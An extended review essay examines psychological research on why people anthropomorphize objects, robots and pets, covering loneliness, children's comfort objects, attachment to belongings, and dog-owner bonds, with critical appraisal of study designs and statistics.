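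A defender of the compensation hypothesis could explain the weak correlations between seeing minds in gadgets, pets and gods by saying that someone who finds company in her dog has no need to find it in her alarm clock. That may be true, but then almost any single measure could fail to show a link with loneliness without counting against the hypothesis. A simpler explanation is that the three have different sources. People mostly get their beliefs about gods from their upbringing and their views of a dog from living with one, and loneliness may have little to do with either.

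### Robots

The evidence on robots is just as mixed, although they should fit the compensation hypothesis better than alarm clocks because some of them can move, speak and respond. Jung and Hahn (2023), in *Social Robots As Companions for Lonely Hearts*, contrast two earlier studies. Eyssel and Reich (2013) found that loneliness made people more inclined to anthropomorphize a robot. Li and colleagues (2020) found that people who were lonely by disposition anthropomorphized a humanlike robot less and were less willing to accept it. They suggested that such people tend to see social situations as threatening and may have found the robot unsettling.

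Jung and Hahn thought the robots' appearance might explain the disagreement. They showed 137 people, mostly young students in South Korea, a 90-second video of someone interacting with one of three robots: the humanoid NAO, the robot dog Aibo or a wheeled machine that beeped and flashed. Loneliness was not clearly linked to how much agency viewers saw in any of the robots. But lonelier viewers tended to credit NAO with slightly more capacity to feel and Aibo with less, and the difference between these two tendencies was statistically significant.

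The result is uncertain because about 45 people saw each robot and the confidence interval for the difference came close to zero (−1.08 to −0.06). Viewers also rated the robots' capacity to feel at an average of only 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, so low scores are a problem here too. If the finding holds up, it is hard to explain as compensation for loneliness, because lonelier viewers saw less feeling in the robot dog. A robot dog that wags its tail at praise seems an easy source of company, and viewers in general credited it with more feeling than the humanoid.

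A set of experiments from China provides stronger evidence against the hypothesis. *Social connectedness amplifies the tendency to attribute human traits to robots* (Hedrih, 2023) describes how Jianning Dang and Li Liu divided 299 adults into three groups. One group recalled times they had felt connected to other people, another recalled times they had felt disconnected, and the third was a control group. All of them then watched a video of a man knocking over a robot and rated how far the robot could think, feel pain or have free will. The connected group gave the highest ratings, even after the researchers adjusted for their better mood. The disconnected group's ratings did not differ from the control group's.

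Dang and Liu propose that people who feel close to others expect social contact to be rewarding, which makes them curious about robots too. In a second experiment, with 200 people, those who felt connected were more interested in interacting with robots, and the more interested people were, the more they anthropomorphized a robot receptionist and Lovot, a companion robot designed to evoke affection. In a third, the researchers led some participants to believe that they themselves were very interested in robots, and these participants then attributed more human qualities to both machines.

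These findings seem to contradict those of Bartz and her colleagues, who found that thinking about a close relationship reduced anthropomorphism. But Bartz's participants judged whether a household gadget, such as an alarm clock, had a mind of its own, while Dang and Liu's first group had just watched a man knock a robot over. People who feel loved may be quicker to sympathize with a victim, and sympathy could raise their estimate of the robot's pain. This can't explain the results for the receptionist and Lovot, which nobody knocked over. A more likely explanation there is that Lovot, unlike an alarm clock, offers something like a relationship.

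Dang and Liu's participants did not interact with a real robot, and neither did Jung and Hahn's. Hedrih warns that people who do might respond differently. The compensation hypothesis concerns people who humanize what is available to them, and a robot on a screen is not really available, because the viewer knows that it will be gone in a minute and a half and cannot keep her company. The same objection applies to all the gadgets that participants only read about, including those in the studies that supported the hypothesis.

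### Lonely people and awkward printers

Gao, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies*, mainly studied why people with more autistic traits anthropomorphize more. Loneliness explained only about a fifth of that link in adults. They also measured loneliness and social contact separately in 217 Chinese adults, and the results help explain why the literature is so confusing.

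Lonelier adults anthropomorphized more (a standardized coefficient of 0.21), as did adults who were in regular contact with more people (0.29). Loneliness was associated with answers to the questionnaire's four questions about the present, while social contact was associated with answers to its five questions about childhood. This explains why both were linked to anthropomorphism, even though loneliness and a wide circle of acquaintances would be expected to have opposite effects.

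For the questions about the present, people say whether digital devices or the weather seem to be deliberately working against them. One of these questions is about the awkward computer or printer from Brédart's study. For the childhood questions, they say whether they used to worry about their toys' feelings and, for instance, put stray toys with the others so that the toys would not be lonely. Gao and colleagues conclude that the two sets of questions measure different kinds of anthropomorphism, one distressed and self-centred and the other caring.

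Loneliness did go with seeing a mind here, as the theory predicts, but it was a hostile mind, such as a printer that is out to get its owner. A wish for company does not obviously explain that, and distrust explains it better. Psychologists have found that chronically lonely people notice social threats faster and expect rejection more often, and a person who expects others to be unkind might expect the same of a printer. Another group of 214 adults in the research supports this reading. Those who more strongly feared criticism and rejection scored higher on the questions about the present, while those who most liked being with other people scored higher on the questions about childhood.

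However, the pattern was less clear among 145 adolescents aged 12 to 14. Lonelier adolescents scored higher on both halves, including the questions about caring for toys. The adolescents were also describing a much more recent childhood than adults do, and sociable adults may simply remember their childhoods as warmer.

### Wanting company, lacking it and distrusting it

The distinction between wanting company and lacking it explains why attachment anxiety predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did, and why interest in robots mattered in Dang and Liu's experiments. It also fits a trial of Replika, a companion app, in which participants with a stronger desire to connect anthropomorphized the chatbot more. Some chronically lonely people have stopped looking for company, so they would have little reason to look for it in a device.

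Gao and colleagues' results also give a reason to doubt this explanation. One of their questionnaires, the Need to Belong Scale, measures how much people want acceptance. It predicted neither half of the anthropomorphism score once the researchers controlled for fear of rejection and enjoyment of company. So "wanting connection" is probably too broad a category. People who want company because they enjoy it may see different things in a machine than people who want it because they are afraid of losing others.

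Distrust explains a different set of findings. If chronic loneliness makes people both want company and distrust it, the two effects could cancel out and produce weak correlations like those of Xiao and colleagues. Distrust might be the stronger effect with an imposing humanoid robot, as Li and colleagues suggested. Temporary loneliness should cause less distrust, because a student who has just watched a sad film has not spent years expecting rejection. *Associations of State and Chronic Loneliness with Interpretation Bias* (2024) hints at such a difference. It reports that people who felt lonely at that moment interpreted non-social material more positively, while chronic loneliness had no such association.

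But if wariness were the main obstacle, experiments that induce temporary loneliness should show the effect most clearly, and they have not. Sandstrom and Dunn found no effect of the film clip, and Dang and Liu's disconnected group saw no more of a mind in the robot than the control group did. Distrust can explain the null results for chronic loneliness, but not these. Perhaps a film clip or a few minutes of unhappy memories does not make people lonely enough. But Hedrih reports that Dang and Liu's participants did feel as the researchers intended, so this explanation is weak for that experiment.

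Measurement remains a problem for every explanation. Researchers have treated low ratings of an imaginary clock, belief in curses, the choice of "thoughtful" for a spaniel and anger at a printer as signs of one tendency, and there is now good reason to think they are not. The evidence does not justify the common claim that lonely people anthropomorphize more. A general effect of chronic loneliness, if it exists, is probably small. It is more plausible that people who are anxious about closeness see more of a mind in things, but the main evidence for that is one study of 178 people, and the finding remains tentative until someone repeats it with a larger sample.

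### What would settle the question

A decisive study would need to use an object that people live with. Researchers could give the same model of small robot to a little over a thousand people, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1, and leave it in their homes for two months. Roomba owners would be cheaper to recruit, but they have already chosen to buy a robot. At the start, participants would complete separate measures of loneliness, attachment anxiety, enjoyment of company and how many people they see.

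Participants would then answer a few short questions several evenings a week, including whether they felt lonely that day and whether the robot seemed pleased to see them or seemed to be getting in the way on purpose. From the repeated answers, researchers could find out whether the same person sees more of a mind in the robot on lonely evenings than on other evenings. Asking about friendly and hostile minds separately would test the idea of distrust. The researchers should also record behavior, such as talking to the robot when nobody else is there, because many adults will deny that a machine has feelings no matter how they treat it.

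To find out whether loneliness is the cause, the researchers would have to change how lonely participants are. They could randomly assign half of the participants to a weekly dinner with the same small group, check that this half became less lonely, and see whether their view of the robot changed. If people humanize a robot to make up for missing company, those who go to the dinners should come to see less of a mind in it, but they should see more of one if Dang and Liu are right that feeling connected makes people more interested in robots.

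## How does a thing become a companion?

People come to love things because they find comfort in them, because they have looked after them, or because they have owned them so long that no replacement would do. Seeing a mind in a thing is not enough to make it a companion. Someone who swears at a printer may treat it as if it had a mind without growing attached to it. The possessions people grieve for often look much less alive than a printer. Many children's dearest possession, for example, is a blanket, which has no face, makes no sound and never moves. It is not obvious that loving a thing for any of these reasons requires people to think it has a mind.

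### Comfort from something that cannot leave

In 1953, the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott gave the best-known explanation of children's attachment to blankets and teddy bears, which he called transitional objects. A baby who is starting to realize that her mother is a separate person who can leave the room uses the blanket as a substitute. Keefer (2011) explains in *Attachment to Objects as a Compensatory Strategy* that the blanket comforts her partly because she can control it completely, unlike her mother. Winnicott also noticed that children choose things that give warmth, move, or otherwise seem to have some "vitality or reality" of their own. So a child may want her comfort object to be a little alive but have no will of its own.

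*Attachment to inanimate objects and early childcare*, a twin study, reports that up to 60% of children in Western countries have a comfort object, and that the rate is significantly lower where young children spend most of the day and night close to their mothers. This is what we would expect if the object stands in for an absent parent. But children with comfort objects do not seem to lack affection, since toddlers who use them tend to be securely attached, according to *Exploring the Relationship Between Transitional Object Attachment and Emotion Regulation in College Students*. Perhaps children want a substitute for their mother only if she is good at comforting them.

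Keefer tested whether adults also turn to their belongings when people let them down. He recruited 99 people online and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group wrote about three recent times when someone close had failed them, and another about times when someone close had helped. The other two groups wrote about strangers who had failed or helped them. Everyone then completed a questionnaire that measures attachment to a person, reworded to ask about "belongings". One statement was "When I am anxious I desperately need to be close to my belongings".

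People who wrote about being let down by someone close scored 3.16 on average. The average was 2.66 for those who wrote about being helped by someone close, 2.65 for those who wrote about being helped by strangers and 2.41 for those who wrote about being let down by strangers. So thinking about close relationships or about unhelpful people was not enough on its own to raise the score. The two groups who wrote about close relationships differed by a little over half a standard deviation, but the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046). A study with about 25 people in each group has only about an even chance of detecting a difference of that size.

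In a second experiment, with 48 people, Keefer compared people reminded of being let down by someone close with people reminded of letting themselves down, which is also unpleasant and personal. The first group again scored higher on attachment to belongings (3.17 against 2.51), and also on attachment anxiety. Keefer concluded that the first reminder made people more anxious about their relationships, which in turn made them more attached to their things. He ruled out attachment avoidance as an explanation, but the confidence intervals for the two effects were almost the same (0.02 to 0.50 through anxiety, −0.02 to 0.45 through avoidance), and a sample of 48 is too small to distinguish them.

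Keefer recognizes that the word "belongings" is too general. Someone who says she feels vulnerable without her belongings may be thinking of her house keys, or of the computer she is using to answer the questions. In *Attachment to objects as compensation for close others' perceived unreliability*, Keefer, Landau and colleagues (2012) addressed this by taking away one particular belonging, the mobile phone. According to Scientific American's *Why We Become So Attached to Our Belongings*, undergraduates wrote about doubts about either their relationships or their own abilities, then handed over their phones until they had finished another piece of writing. Those who had written about their relationships reported more anxiety at being separated from their phones and finished the task faster to get them back.

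A phone is an awkward choice, because a student who has just been worrying about her boyfriend has a good reason to check whether he has texted. The researchers found the same result after adjusting for how useful participants thought the phone was for keeping in touch. That helps, but a general rating of usefulness may not measure how much someone wants to send a message at that moment.

These experiments show that people want their belongings more, but not that having them helps. In *The Use of Material Objects as a Secure Base*, Keefer (2014) tested whether belongings give people the confidence to try new things. In the first of five studies, 103 students memorized sentences about either caring relationships ("Jean comforted her child") or doubtful ones ("Jean is worried her boyfriend will leave her"). Each student then wrote their own initials, the name of someone close, or the name of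 an object they wished they owned on a sheet in a picture frame, and stood the frame on the desk.

After the worrying sentences, students who had written their initials rated their interest in new experiences at 4.89 out of 7, compared with 5.41 for those who had named an object and 5.49 for those who had named a person. After the comforting sentences, students who had named an object reported less interest than those who had written their initials, at 4.94 compared with 5.50. Naming an object seemed to help only students who had some reason to doubt other people.

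However, these students didn't own the objects they named. Most chose better versions of things they already had, such as a new car or new clothes. A car they have never driven can't have already comforted them, as a child's blanket has comforted the child. In the last study, Keefer gave participants an object to think about. Among those unsure of other people's support, thinking about the object increased their willingness to explore only if they saw it as dependable.

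People don't need to perceive a mind in an object to get this kind of comfort from it, and perceiving one might even reduce the comfort. Keefer argues that objects reassure people who fear abandonment because objects cannot abandon anyone. Of the two dimensions that Gray and colleagues found, agency is the one that threatens this reassurance, since a teddy bear that could make plans might decide to leave. The capacity to feel poses no such threat, and the ideal comfort object may be a bear that can be fond of its owner but can't leave. Some people do seem to benefit from seeing a mind in their things. Scientific American reports a later experiment in which Keefer found that reminding people of a favourite belonging made them readier to explore and take risks if they had a strong general tendency to anthropomorphize.

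### The copying machine

Parents who have tried to replace a child's lost blanket know that another soft one often doesn't comfort the child as well, even with time. This suggests that the first blanket didn't comfort the child only because it was soft and always there. Hood and Bloom (2008) tested this in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* by offering young children a supposedly identical replacement.

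The University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets* describes an experiment in which psychologists showed children a scientific-looking machine that could apparently copy any object. The machine was really a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice put in the replicas from behind a screen. A quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy the toy they took to bed every night, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back. Children were more willing to accept a duplicate of a toy that was merely a favourite.

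The refusals are weaker evidence. A child may refuse to put her bear in a strange machine because she fears the machine will damage or keep it, just as an adult might refuse to put in her passport. The children who allowed the copying and then asked for the original provide stronger evidence, because they chose with both toys in front of them. They apparently cared which toy they got as well as what it was like.

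Even so, some of the children may have doubted that the copy was perfect. A child knows the smell and feel of her comfort object well, and might reasonably suspect that a machine would get them wrong. Alice, a foster child quoted in *Understanding the Subjective Well-Being of 10-and-11-year Old Foster Children in Wales*, has had her blanket since birth and has never washed it, because its scent is "really like home". A copy without that scent would lack what she values in the blanket.

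The experiment also doesn't show why the original matters. A child might think that her bear knows her and that the copy would be a stranger, or she might just think that the original is hers. Hood and Bloom's second study shows that an object can be irreplaceable without having a mind. Children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but showed no such preference for another kind of valuable object. They valued the Queen's possession for its history, presumably without thinking that it remembered her.

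Another experiment with a copying machine suggests how a perceived mind could add to this. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, five- and six-year-olds watched a machine appear to duplicate a live hamster. They thought the copy had more of the original's physical properties than of its memories, and the difference was larger when the original had a name. If a child believes that her bear remembers their holidays together, she may expect a copy to look right but remember nothing. This is a guess, because the experiment used a hamster, which has a memory, and a toy bear does not.

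Some adults who are attached to an object would accept a replacement. In *Deco*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people about soft toys and keepsakes they had been attached to for at least six months. Five were attached to the particular object and what they had been through with it. One of them had taken a toy seal with him through internships in several countries. A sixth, a woman who squeezed a plush aubergine to relieve stress, would have accepted another of the same shape. The other three valued the object mainly as a link to a story or a person. Nine participants are too few to show much about how common each kind of bond is.

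### Looking after things

In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain features make people want to care for whatever has them. His *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema, includes a large head with a domed forehead, large low-set eyes, round cheeks, short thick limbs, a rounded body and a soft, elastic surface. He later added clumsy movement. Most soft toys have nearly all of these features. Lorenz thought the response was innate and that animals and dolls could also trigger it.

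*Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* (Kawaguchi and Waller, 2024) reviews how well the idea has held up. Lorenz relied on his own impressions, which later researchers tested by altering photographs. In the standard experiment, Melanie Glocker and her colleagues gave the babies in photographs wider faces, larger foreheads and eyes, and smaller noses and mouths. People rated these babies as cuter and felt more inclined to look after them. People also found adults and cats cuter when researchers made their faces more babyish, and researchers have reported similar effects with cars.

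It is less clear that the response is innate. Children aged three to six look longer at faces with these features, but they have already had years of picture books and toys. Babies aged three and a half months and six months looked longer at adults than at other babies. Brain scans are also inconsistent. Glocker's group found that babyish faces increased activity in a brain region involved in reward in women without children, but another group found no difference in mothers. The ratings are good evidence that the response exists, which matters more for attachment to objects than its origin.

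In *Beyond the baby schema*, Ohashi and Nittono (2026) tested how cute people find objects they might keep. They showed 198 people in Japan and 199 in the United States photographs of two stuffed animals, a panda and a triceratops, and two cylindrical pillows. The person in each photograph either held the object or had their hands on the table. Viewers found the animals far cuter than the pillows. The type of object accounted for about 80% of the relevant variation in ratings across both countries, and whether it was held accounted for only 2%. The 80% figure exaggerates the importance of babyish proportions, because a toy panda differs from a pillow in many other ways, such as having a face and representing an animal.

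Cuteness can draw someone to a toy, but it isn't enough to create a bond, just as people can coo at a stranger's puppy without becoming attached to it. Caring for the toy may create that bond. A child who has made a bed for a toy has a reason to go back and check on it. She has also begun to act as if it could be cold, and treating it as if it matters may lead her to feel that it does. Keefer's questionnaire measures this kind of care as part of attachment, with statements such as "It makes me feel better when I spend time taking care of my belongings."

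*A Smart Toy Intervention to Promote Emotion Regulation in Middle Childhood* describes a trial in which 11 children took home an interactive toy creature and bonded with it within about a week. All the children named the toy and treated it as a living thing that needed care. Seven were very protective, and made it beds or clothes, soothed it when it seemed stressed, or restricted how other people could handle it. One parent reported that her daughter and the toy were "instantly connected". The trial had no comparison group with a toy that needed no care, so it can't show that caring for the toy created the bond. The children may instead have loved it because it was new and responded to them, and cared for it because they loved it.

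Caring for an object comes closer to requiring a perceived mind than taking comfort from it does. A child who tucks in a toy to keep it warm is treating it as able to feel, though not necessarily as able to think. Cuteness may encourage this. *Kindchenschema and cuteness elicit interest in caring for and playing with young children* cites the theory that cuteness prompts people to think about another's mental states as well as to protect them. But people can care for an object without perceiving a mind in it, as when they oil cricket bats or polish cars with great tenderness, often only because they want them to last.

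### Possessions as part of the self

The psychologist William James suggested in 1890 that a person's self includes the things she owns. He wrote that our collections become, "with different degrees of intimacy, parts of our empirical selves". The consumer researcher Russell Belk developed this idea in the late 1980s as the "extended self". According to Scientific American, he documented victims of natural disasters who felt personally injured by losing their possessions.

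Experiments on five-year-olds by the psychologist Gil Diesendruck and a colleague give the idea some support. Each child won one rigged computer game and lost another, and after each game an adult asked whether the child would lend a favourite possession to another child for a night. The children were almost twice as likely to agree after winning. They were equally willing to lend things they cared about less whether they had won or lost, so losing hadn't simply made them less generous. Diesendruck interprets this as a child holding on to part of herself when her confidence is low. But a child who has just lost may also want comfort that night, which Winnicott's theory would explain equally well.

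Children also seem to think that they leave something of themselves in their belongings. Diesendruck and his colleagues asked children whether they would give a favourite shirt to a child who hits her friends. They refused, but some were more willing if an adult washed the shirt thoroughly first. This makes sense only if they wanted to remove some trace of themselves, since washing the shirt beforehand can't protect anyone the other child hits or keep it clean once she wears it.

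If a possession is part of its owner, losing it should feel like an injury rather than a bereavement. A carpenter who loses his grandfather's chisels does not worry about the chisels' welfare. The idea of the extended self therefore doesn't explain why people would see a mind in an object. Because a companion has to be someone else, regarding an object as part of oneself may even be a reason not to see a mind in it.

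An object often becomes a companion because its owner connects it with another person. Keefer cites interviews with hundreds of Chicago households, whose members mostly valued their belongings, such as a table where the family had gathered, as reminders of relationships. *The object of my affection*, by Bell and Spikins, discusses a teddy bear now in the Canadian War Museum. A girl called Aileen Rogers had used it for comfort before giving it to her father, Lawrence, who kept it close until he died. The bear was probably a substitute parent for Aileen and a reminder of his daughter for Lawrence, and only Aileen needed to imagine that it was someone.

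Effort adds to an object's history. One of the people Jiang and colleagues interviewed had searched for half a year for an elephant-shaped backpack, and called finding it "kind of like a destiny between him and me". The word "him" suggests that she personified the backpack, but we can't tell whether the search made her love it or she searched because she already longed for one. The evidence on naming is slightly better, because the researchers in the hamster experiment chose when to use a name. Naming the hamster made children more inclined to think that its memories belonged only to it. A name may likewise set a toy apart from others of its kind, although Brédart's participants often named things without believing they had minds.

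### A bear kept for thirty years

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) interviewed Rachel Feldman, an insurance worker who at 31 still slept with her teddy bear from when she was a baby, and found this embarrassing. The newspaper also cites a YouGov survey of 6,000 adults in which 23% said they had regularly slept with a stuffed animal, including nearly as many men as women.

A woman with a similar bear might reach for it after a row with her boyfriend but barely notice it in a good month. She would then be using it for security, much as Keefer's participants turned to their belongings after thinking about people who had let them down. In time, she might find the same comfort in a different bear.

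Now suppose she leaves the bear on a train and a friend finds her an identical one online. If she thanks the friend and puts the new bear in a cupboard, the particular bear mattered to her. She may miss its history. In that case, finding one of its ears under a seat would console her a little, as a photograph of her childhood bedroom might. If she misses the bear itself, the ear wouldn't console her and might make things worse.

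She might also find the bear squashed behind the bed one morning and apologize to it. She is treating it as something that can be uncomfortable, though she would probably laugh if asked whether she believed that. Lorenz's features cannot explain much of this after thirty years, because the bear's fur is flat, its cheeks have sunk and it may have lost an eye. A cute face better explains why her parents bought the bear than why she kept it. The damage has made it easier to tell apart from the factory's other bears and has given her something to mend.

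### Which comes first, the mind or the bond?

The woman's apology could mean that she loves the bear because she has always thought of it as someone, or that she came to think of it as someone because she loved it. At least for comfort objects, the second seems more likely to be how the bond begins. A baby clutching a blanket probably didn't first conclude that it has feelings. Gjersoe, Hall and Hood give their main finding in their title, *Children attribute mental lives to toys only when they are emotionally attached to them*. If seeing a mind came first, we would expect children to see minds in many toys they didn't yet love. However, the researchers could not control which toys the children loved, so the finding doesn't rule out that children become attached to the toys that most seem to have a mind.

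Becoming attached to a thing could lead people to see a mind in it in several ways. A child takes her favourite toy everywhere, so she has more chances to talk to it and imagine its replies. She also has more reason to care what it would feel. Some of this is surely pretence. *Imagining Others' Minds* describes a girl, observed by the psychologist Jean Piaget, who always brought home several pebbles at once so that none would be lonely. Piaget thought young children really believed such things, but later research found that children can distinguish living things from objects by the age of three. A child who says her toy rabbit is sad may know that it is only a toy, and may be pretending because it makes the game more fun.

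An object's apparent mind can also deepen a person's attachment to it. Jiang and colleagues built a phone app that gives a person's own cherished object a digital character with memories and a life of its own. Seventeen people used it for a week. They reported that the character's activities made the physical toy seem more alive, and that their bond deepened when their exchanges with the character were emotionally engaging, not simply frequent. All of them knew the character was an AI system. The trial had no comparison group, and the participants already had an object they loved, so it shows at most that an apparent mind can strengthen an existing bond.

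An owner's grief for a lost object may depend less on whether she first grew attached to it or first saw a mind in it than on whether she sees a mind in it now. Someone who loses a ring mourns what it meant to her, while someone who leaves her teddy bear on a train may also lie awake thinking that it is cold and wondering whether it knows she is looking for it.

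## Why do people treat pets as family?

Unlike teddy bears, pets have minds and respond to the people they live with, so someone who treats a dog as a member of the family is at least partly right about the dog. In *Anthropomorphism and Anthropomorphic Selection* (2003), James Serpell, who studies relations between people and animals, writes that owners all over the world share their own food with their pets, give them human names and celebrate their birthdays. They also take sick pets to specialists and mourn dead ones, sometimes with a funeral in a pet cemetery. *Disenfranchised Guilt*, a 2022 study, found similarities between the guilt people feel towards their dogs and the guilt parents feel towards their children.

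### What owners get right, and the guilty look

Few people now doubt that dogs feel pain and fear. There is also good evidence that pets become attached to particular people. *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* (Prato-Previde, Basso Ricci and Colombo, 2022) reviews experiments in which dogs and cats looked to their owners for protection and reassurance, much as infants look to a parent.

Dogs also seem to notice which person can help them. *Disentangling help-seeking and giving up* (2022) reports an experiment in which dogs could not get a toy out of a box. When the owner was responsible for the task, the dogs took a median of 57 seconds to look at the owner and 90 seconds to look at the experimenter. When the experimenter was responsible, they took about the same time to look at each (48 and 46 seconds). An owner who thinks her dog is asking her for help may well be right, even if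 the dog has no idea what she knows.

It is more doubtful that dogs feel guilt. To feel guilty about damaging a sofa, a dog would have to judge its own behaviour against a rule. Many owners are sure their dogs do this, because they come home to a dog that cowers and looks away before they have found the damage.

In 2009, the psychologist Alexandra Horowitz tested what causes the "guilty look" in dogs. Owners forbade their dogs to take a piece of food and left the room. The dog then ate the food, or the experimenter removed it. Whether or not they had eaten it, dogs showed more of the guilty look when their owners came back and scolded them than when their owners greeted them warmly. The look was most intense in dogs that had not eaten the food but were scolded anyway, perhaps because they did not expect it. Horowitz concluded that the look is a fearful response to scolding.

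This result doesn't address owners who say they see the look before they scold. Julie Hecht and two colleagues tested that claim in 2012 by asking owners to judge from their dog's greeting whether it had eaten forbidden food. The owners were right more often than chance, but they had already seen how their dogs behaved in an earlier round. The owners most likely to be relying on the greeting alone could not judge reliably. Hecht concludes that the look "does not, unto itself, signify knowledge of a misdeed".

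Ostojić, Tkalčić and Clayton (2015), in *Are owners' reports of their dogs' 'guilty look' influenced…*, ran a stricter version with 96 owners in Croatia. They randomly chose which dogs would have the chance to eat the food, and told the owners to watch their dogs for ten seconds without speaking to or touching them. Of the 48 owners whose dogs had eaten the food, 26 said their dog had eaten it, as did 26 of the 48 whose dogs had not. Whether the food was still visible when the owner returned made no difference. However, an experimenter stayed with the dog throughout and sometimes tapped the floor near the food to draw the dog's attention to it, which some dogs may have taken as permission.

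These experiments show that owners can't detect guilt from a dog's guilty look, not that dogs cannot feel it. The mistake is easy to repeat because an owner who shouts about a chewed cushion will see the dog cower and take that as a confession.

If owners make such mistakes because they reason from what they know about people, learning more about animals should help correct them. In one study that Prato-Previde and colleagues describe, veterinary students near the end of their training did rate animals as less sentient than students near the beginning. But the lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate, since a vet can also be wrong by underestimating a cat's pain. The students may instead have rated animals lower because they had become used to treating them as patients.

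Having a mind isn't enough for an animal to be treated as family, either. Pigs have minds, and people who are fond of animals often avoid discomfort about eating pigs by denying that pigs can suffer. In China and Vietnam, people keep dogs as pets and also eat them. Owners probably see more of a mind in an animal partly because it is theirs. *How happy is your pet*, a paper on animal welfare, notes that attachment seems to strengthen anthropomorphism, as it may with children's toys.

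### A dog as an attachment figure

Zilcha-Mano, Mikulincer and Shaver (2011), in *An attachment perspective on human–pet relationships*, argue that a pet can be an attachment figure because owners feel that it loves them unconditionally and does not judge them. Pets do not closely fit Bowlby's description of an attachment figure as someone "stronger and wiser", since they cannot give advice and depend on their owners for food. But the paper cites earlier research suggesting that they meet all four markers of an attachment figure: owners seek their company, turn to them for comfort, draw confidence from them and grieve when they die.

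The secure base was the hardest marker to find in Cheng Yu's bond with her chatbot, but Zilcha-Mano, Mikulincer and Shaver tested it with pets in *Pets as safe havens and secure bases* (2012). They visited 165 dog and cat owners at home in Israel and asked them to list their goals for the future. Beforehand, a third of the owners wrote about their pet, which then stayed in the room while they listed their goals. Another third wrote about their pet while it was elsewhere in the house, and the rest wrote about someone they barely knew. The three groups listed an average of 6.2, 5.5 and 4.4 goals, and both pet groups were more confident of achieving theirs than the third group.

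A second experiment tested whether pets act as a safe haven by giving 120 owners word puzzles that were almost impossible to solve. During the puzzles, systolic blood pressure averaged 121 in owners who had their pet in the room, 119 in those who had only thought about their pet, and 124 in those who had thought about an acquaintance.

Thinking about the pet worked about as well as having it there, so stroking the dog can't explain the results. But the comparison with an acquaintance is weak, because writing about anything a person loves might put her in a better mood than writing about an acquaintance, and a good mood could produce a longer list of goals. The best reason to think that attachment matters is that owners who kept their pets at an emotional distance listed hardly any more goals with the pet in mind, and their blood pressure was no lower.

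Zilcha-Mano and colleagues had developed the Pet Attachment Questionnaire to identify such owners. They began with 50 statements, more than half adapted from questionnaires about human relationships and others from interviews with pet owners. After 302 owners rated how well each statement described them, the researchers kept 26. Thirteen measure attachment anxiety towards the pet, such as "I need a lot of reassurance from my pet that it loves me". The other 13 measure avoidance, such as "I prefer not to be too close to my pet". The two scores are almost unrelated, so an owner can score high on both. Cat owners scored slightly higher on avoidance than dog owners (2.60 against 2.27 out of 7), perhaps because cats keep more to themselves or because people who like some distance choose cats.

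Unlike the Lexington scale, these scores don't measure the strength of a bond. Two people may love their dogs equally, but only one may get upset when her dog prefers to sit with her husband. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues also tested whether the scores reflect expectations that owners might not admit to. They showed 93 owners sentences such as "If I trust my pet, then it will…", each followed by a string of letters, and timed how quickly the owners could tell whether the letters formed a word. Owners who were more anxious about their pets were faster to recognize words such as "disappoint".

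The questionnaire also helps to explain differences in grief. Among 137 people whose pet had died within the previous five years, those who scored high on attachment anxiety towards the pet recalled being more preoccupied with the death and blaming themselves more, while those who scored high on avoidance recalled less of both. Attachment anxiety towards other people predicted none of the 13 reactions in the study. However, these owners described both the bond and their grief after the pet had died, so those who remembered grieving intensely may also have overestimated how much they had worried about the pet.

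Not everyone accepts that owners have a separate attachment style for their pets. In *Measurement of attachment*, Halbreich et al. (2024) object that researchers often use "attachment" to mean only the strength of a bond. They add that a person's general attachment style may influence how she treats her dog even if she has no distinct style for the dog. Survey questions can also fail to distinguish the four markers of attachment. *Factors of pet ownership associated with human health* (2026), a representative Swiss survey, measured the secure base with the statement "I feel this animal is part of my family", but many people would say the same of a brother who gives them no confidence.

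### Eye contact and oxytocin

Some researchers think dogs have come to trigger the biological system that bonds parents to babies. Their main evidence involves oxytocin, a hormone with roles in birth, nursing and social bonding. *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship* (2019) reports that oxytocin in wild chimpanzees' urine rises after grooming, and rises more when the two animals have a close bond.

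In *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds* (2015), Miho Nagasawa and colleagues measured oxytocin in the urine of dogs and their owners before and after they spent half an hour together. They did the same with hand-reared wolves and their owners. Oxytocin rose in the dogs that gazed at their owners longest, and in those owners, but not in the wolves or their owners. The longer a dog gazed, the more its owner's oxytocin tended to rise (a correlation of 0.53). In a second experiment, the researchers gave dogs oxytocin in a nasal spray. Female dogs then gazed at their owners longer, and their owners' oxytocin rose.

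Nagasawa and her colleagues proposed a loop in which the dog's gaze raises the owner's oxytocin, the owner becomes more affectionate, the affection raises the dog's oxytocin, and the dog gazes more. Because they did not find the loop in wolves, they suggested that it evolved as people domesticated dogs.

The comparison with wolves is the weakest part. In a commentary, Kekecs, Szollosi and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data and found that oxytocin rose in women who owned dogs and in women who owned wolves, while in men it stayed level or fell slightly. Women made up 82% of the dog owners but only 55% of the wolf owners, which could explain why the two groups differed. The difference between men and women was just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.054), while the difference between dog and wolf owners was far from significant (*p* = 0.66).

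The analysis of gazing compared 28 dogs with only 11 wolves. Kekecs and colleagues calculated that even if gazing and oxytocin were as closely linked in wolves as in dogs, a test of 11 wolves would miss the link 71% of the time. They also tested directly whether the link differed between the two species and found no significant difference. A convincing test would need about 44 wolves, or several measurements from each of the 11.

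In another commentary, Fiset and Plourde (2015) point out that learning could produce the same loop. All the dogs were adults, and an owner who responds warmly whenever her dog looks at her is training it to look. Learning would also help explain why oxytocin rose only in the dogs that gazed for longest, which would be surprising if every dog inherited the loop. Fiset and Plourde were "astonished" that at least one of the researchers had taken part with his own two dogs, since he knew what the team hoped to find.

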